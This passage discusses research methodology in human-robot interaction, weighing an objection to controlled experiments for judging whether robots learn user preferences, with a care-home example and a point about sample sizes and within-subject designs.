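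Her objection is especially strong for preference inference. A researcher who observes breakfast at a care home for a week might notice that residents like to finish a conversation before the next spoonful. She would probably not learn this from a rating scale written beforehand, however many people filled it in.

Hoffman and Zhao had already answered part of the objection in the primer. They call experiments one approach among many, say that other methods often give deeper and more relevant knowledge, and warn against imposing one discipline's standards on the whole field. They also suggest combining a cheap online study, a controlled laboratory study and a field study. Fischer worries less about the primer's recommendations than that readers may forget its criteria apply only to some kinds of work. Trafton, Raymond and Khemlani (2021), in *The Power of Theory*, expected researchers to use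 it as intended, as a guide to running experiments with people. Seibt, Vestergaard and Damholdt, in *The Complexity of Human Social Interactions Calls for Mixed Methods in HRI*, take a middle position and want quantitative methods to be part of a mixed approach.

The figure of 64 is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, since studies in which everyone tries both robots need far fewer people. More importantly, if results do depend so heavily on the people and the setting, no single study, wherever it takes place, can give enough evidence to claim that a robot has learned what users want.

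Researchers studying a care home with 12 residents can still get strong evidence without recruiting 64 people if they limit their claim to those 12. They could first watch and interview the residents to find out which features matter to them, then let the robot learn, and finally test it on many of each resident's choices over several weeks.
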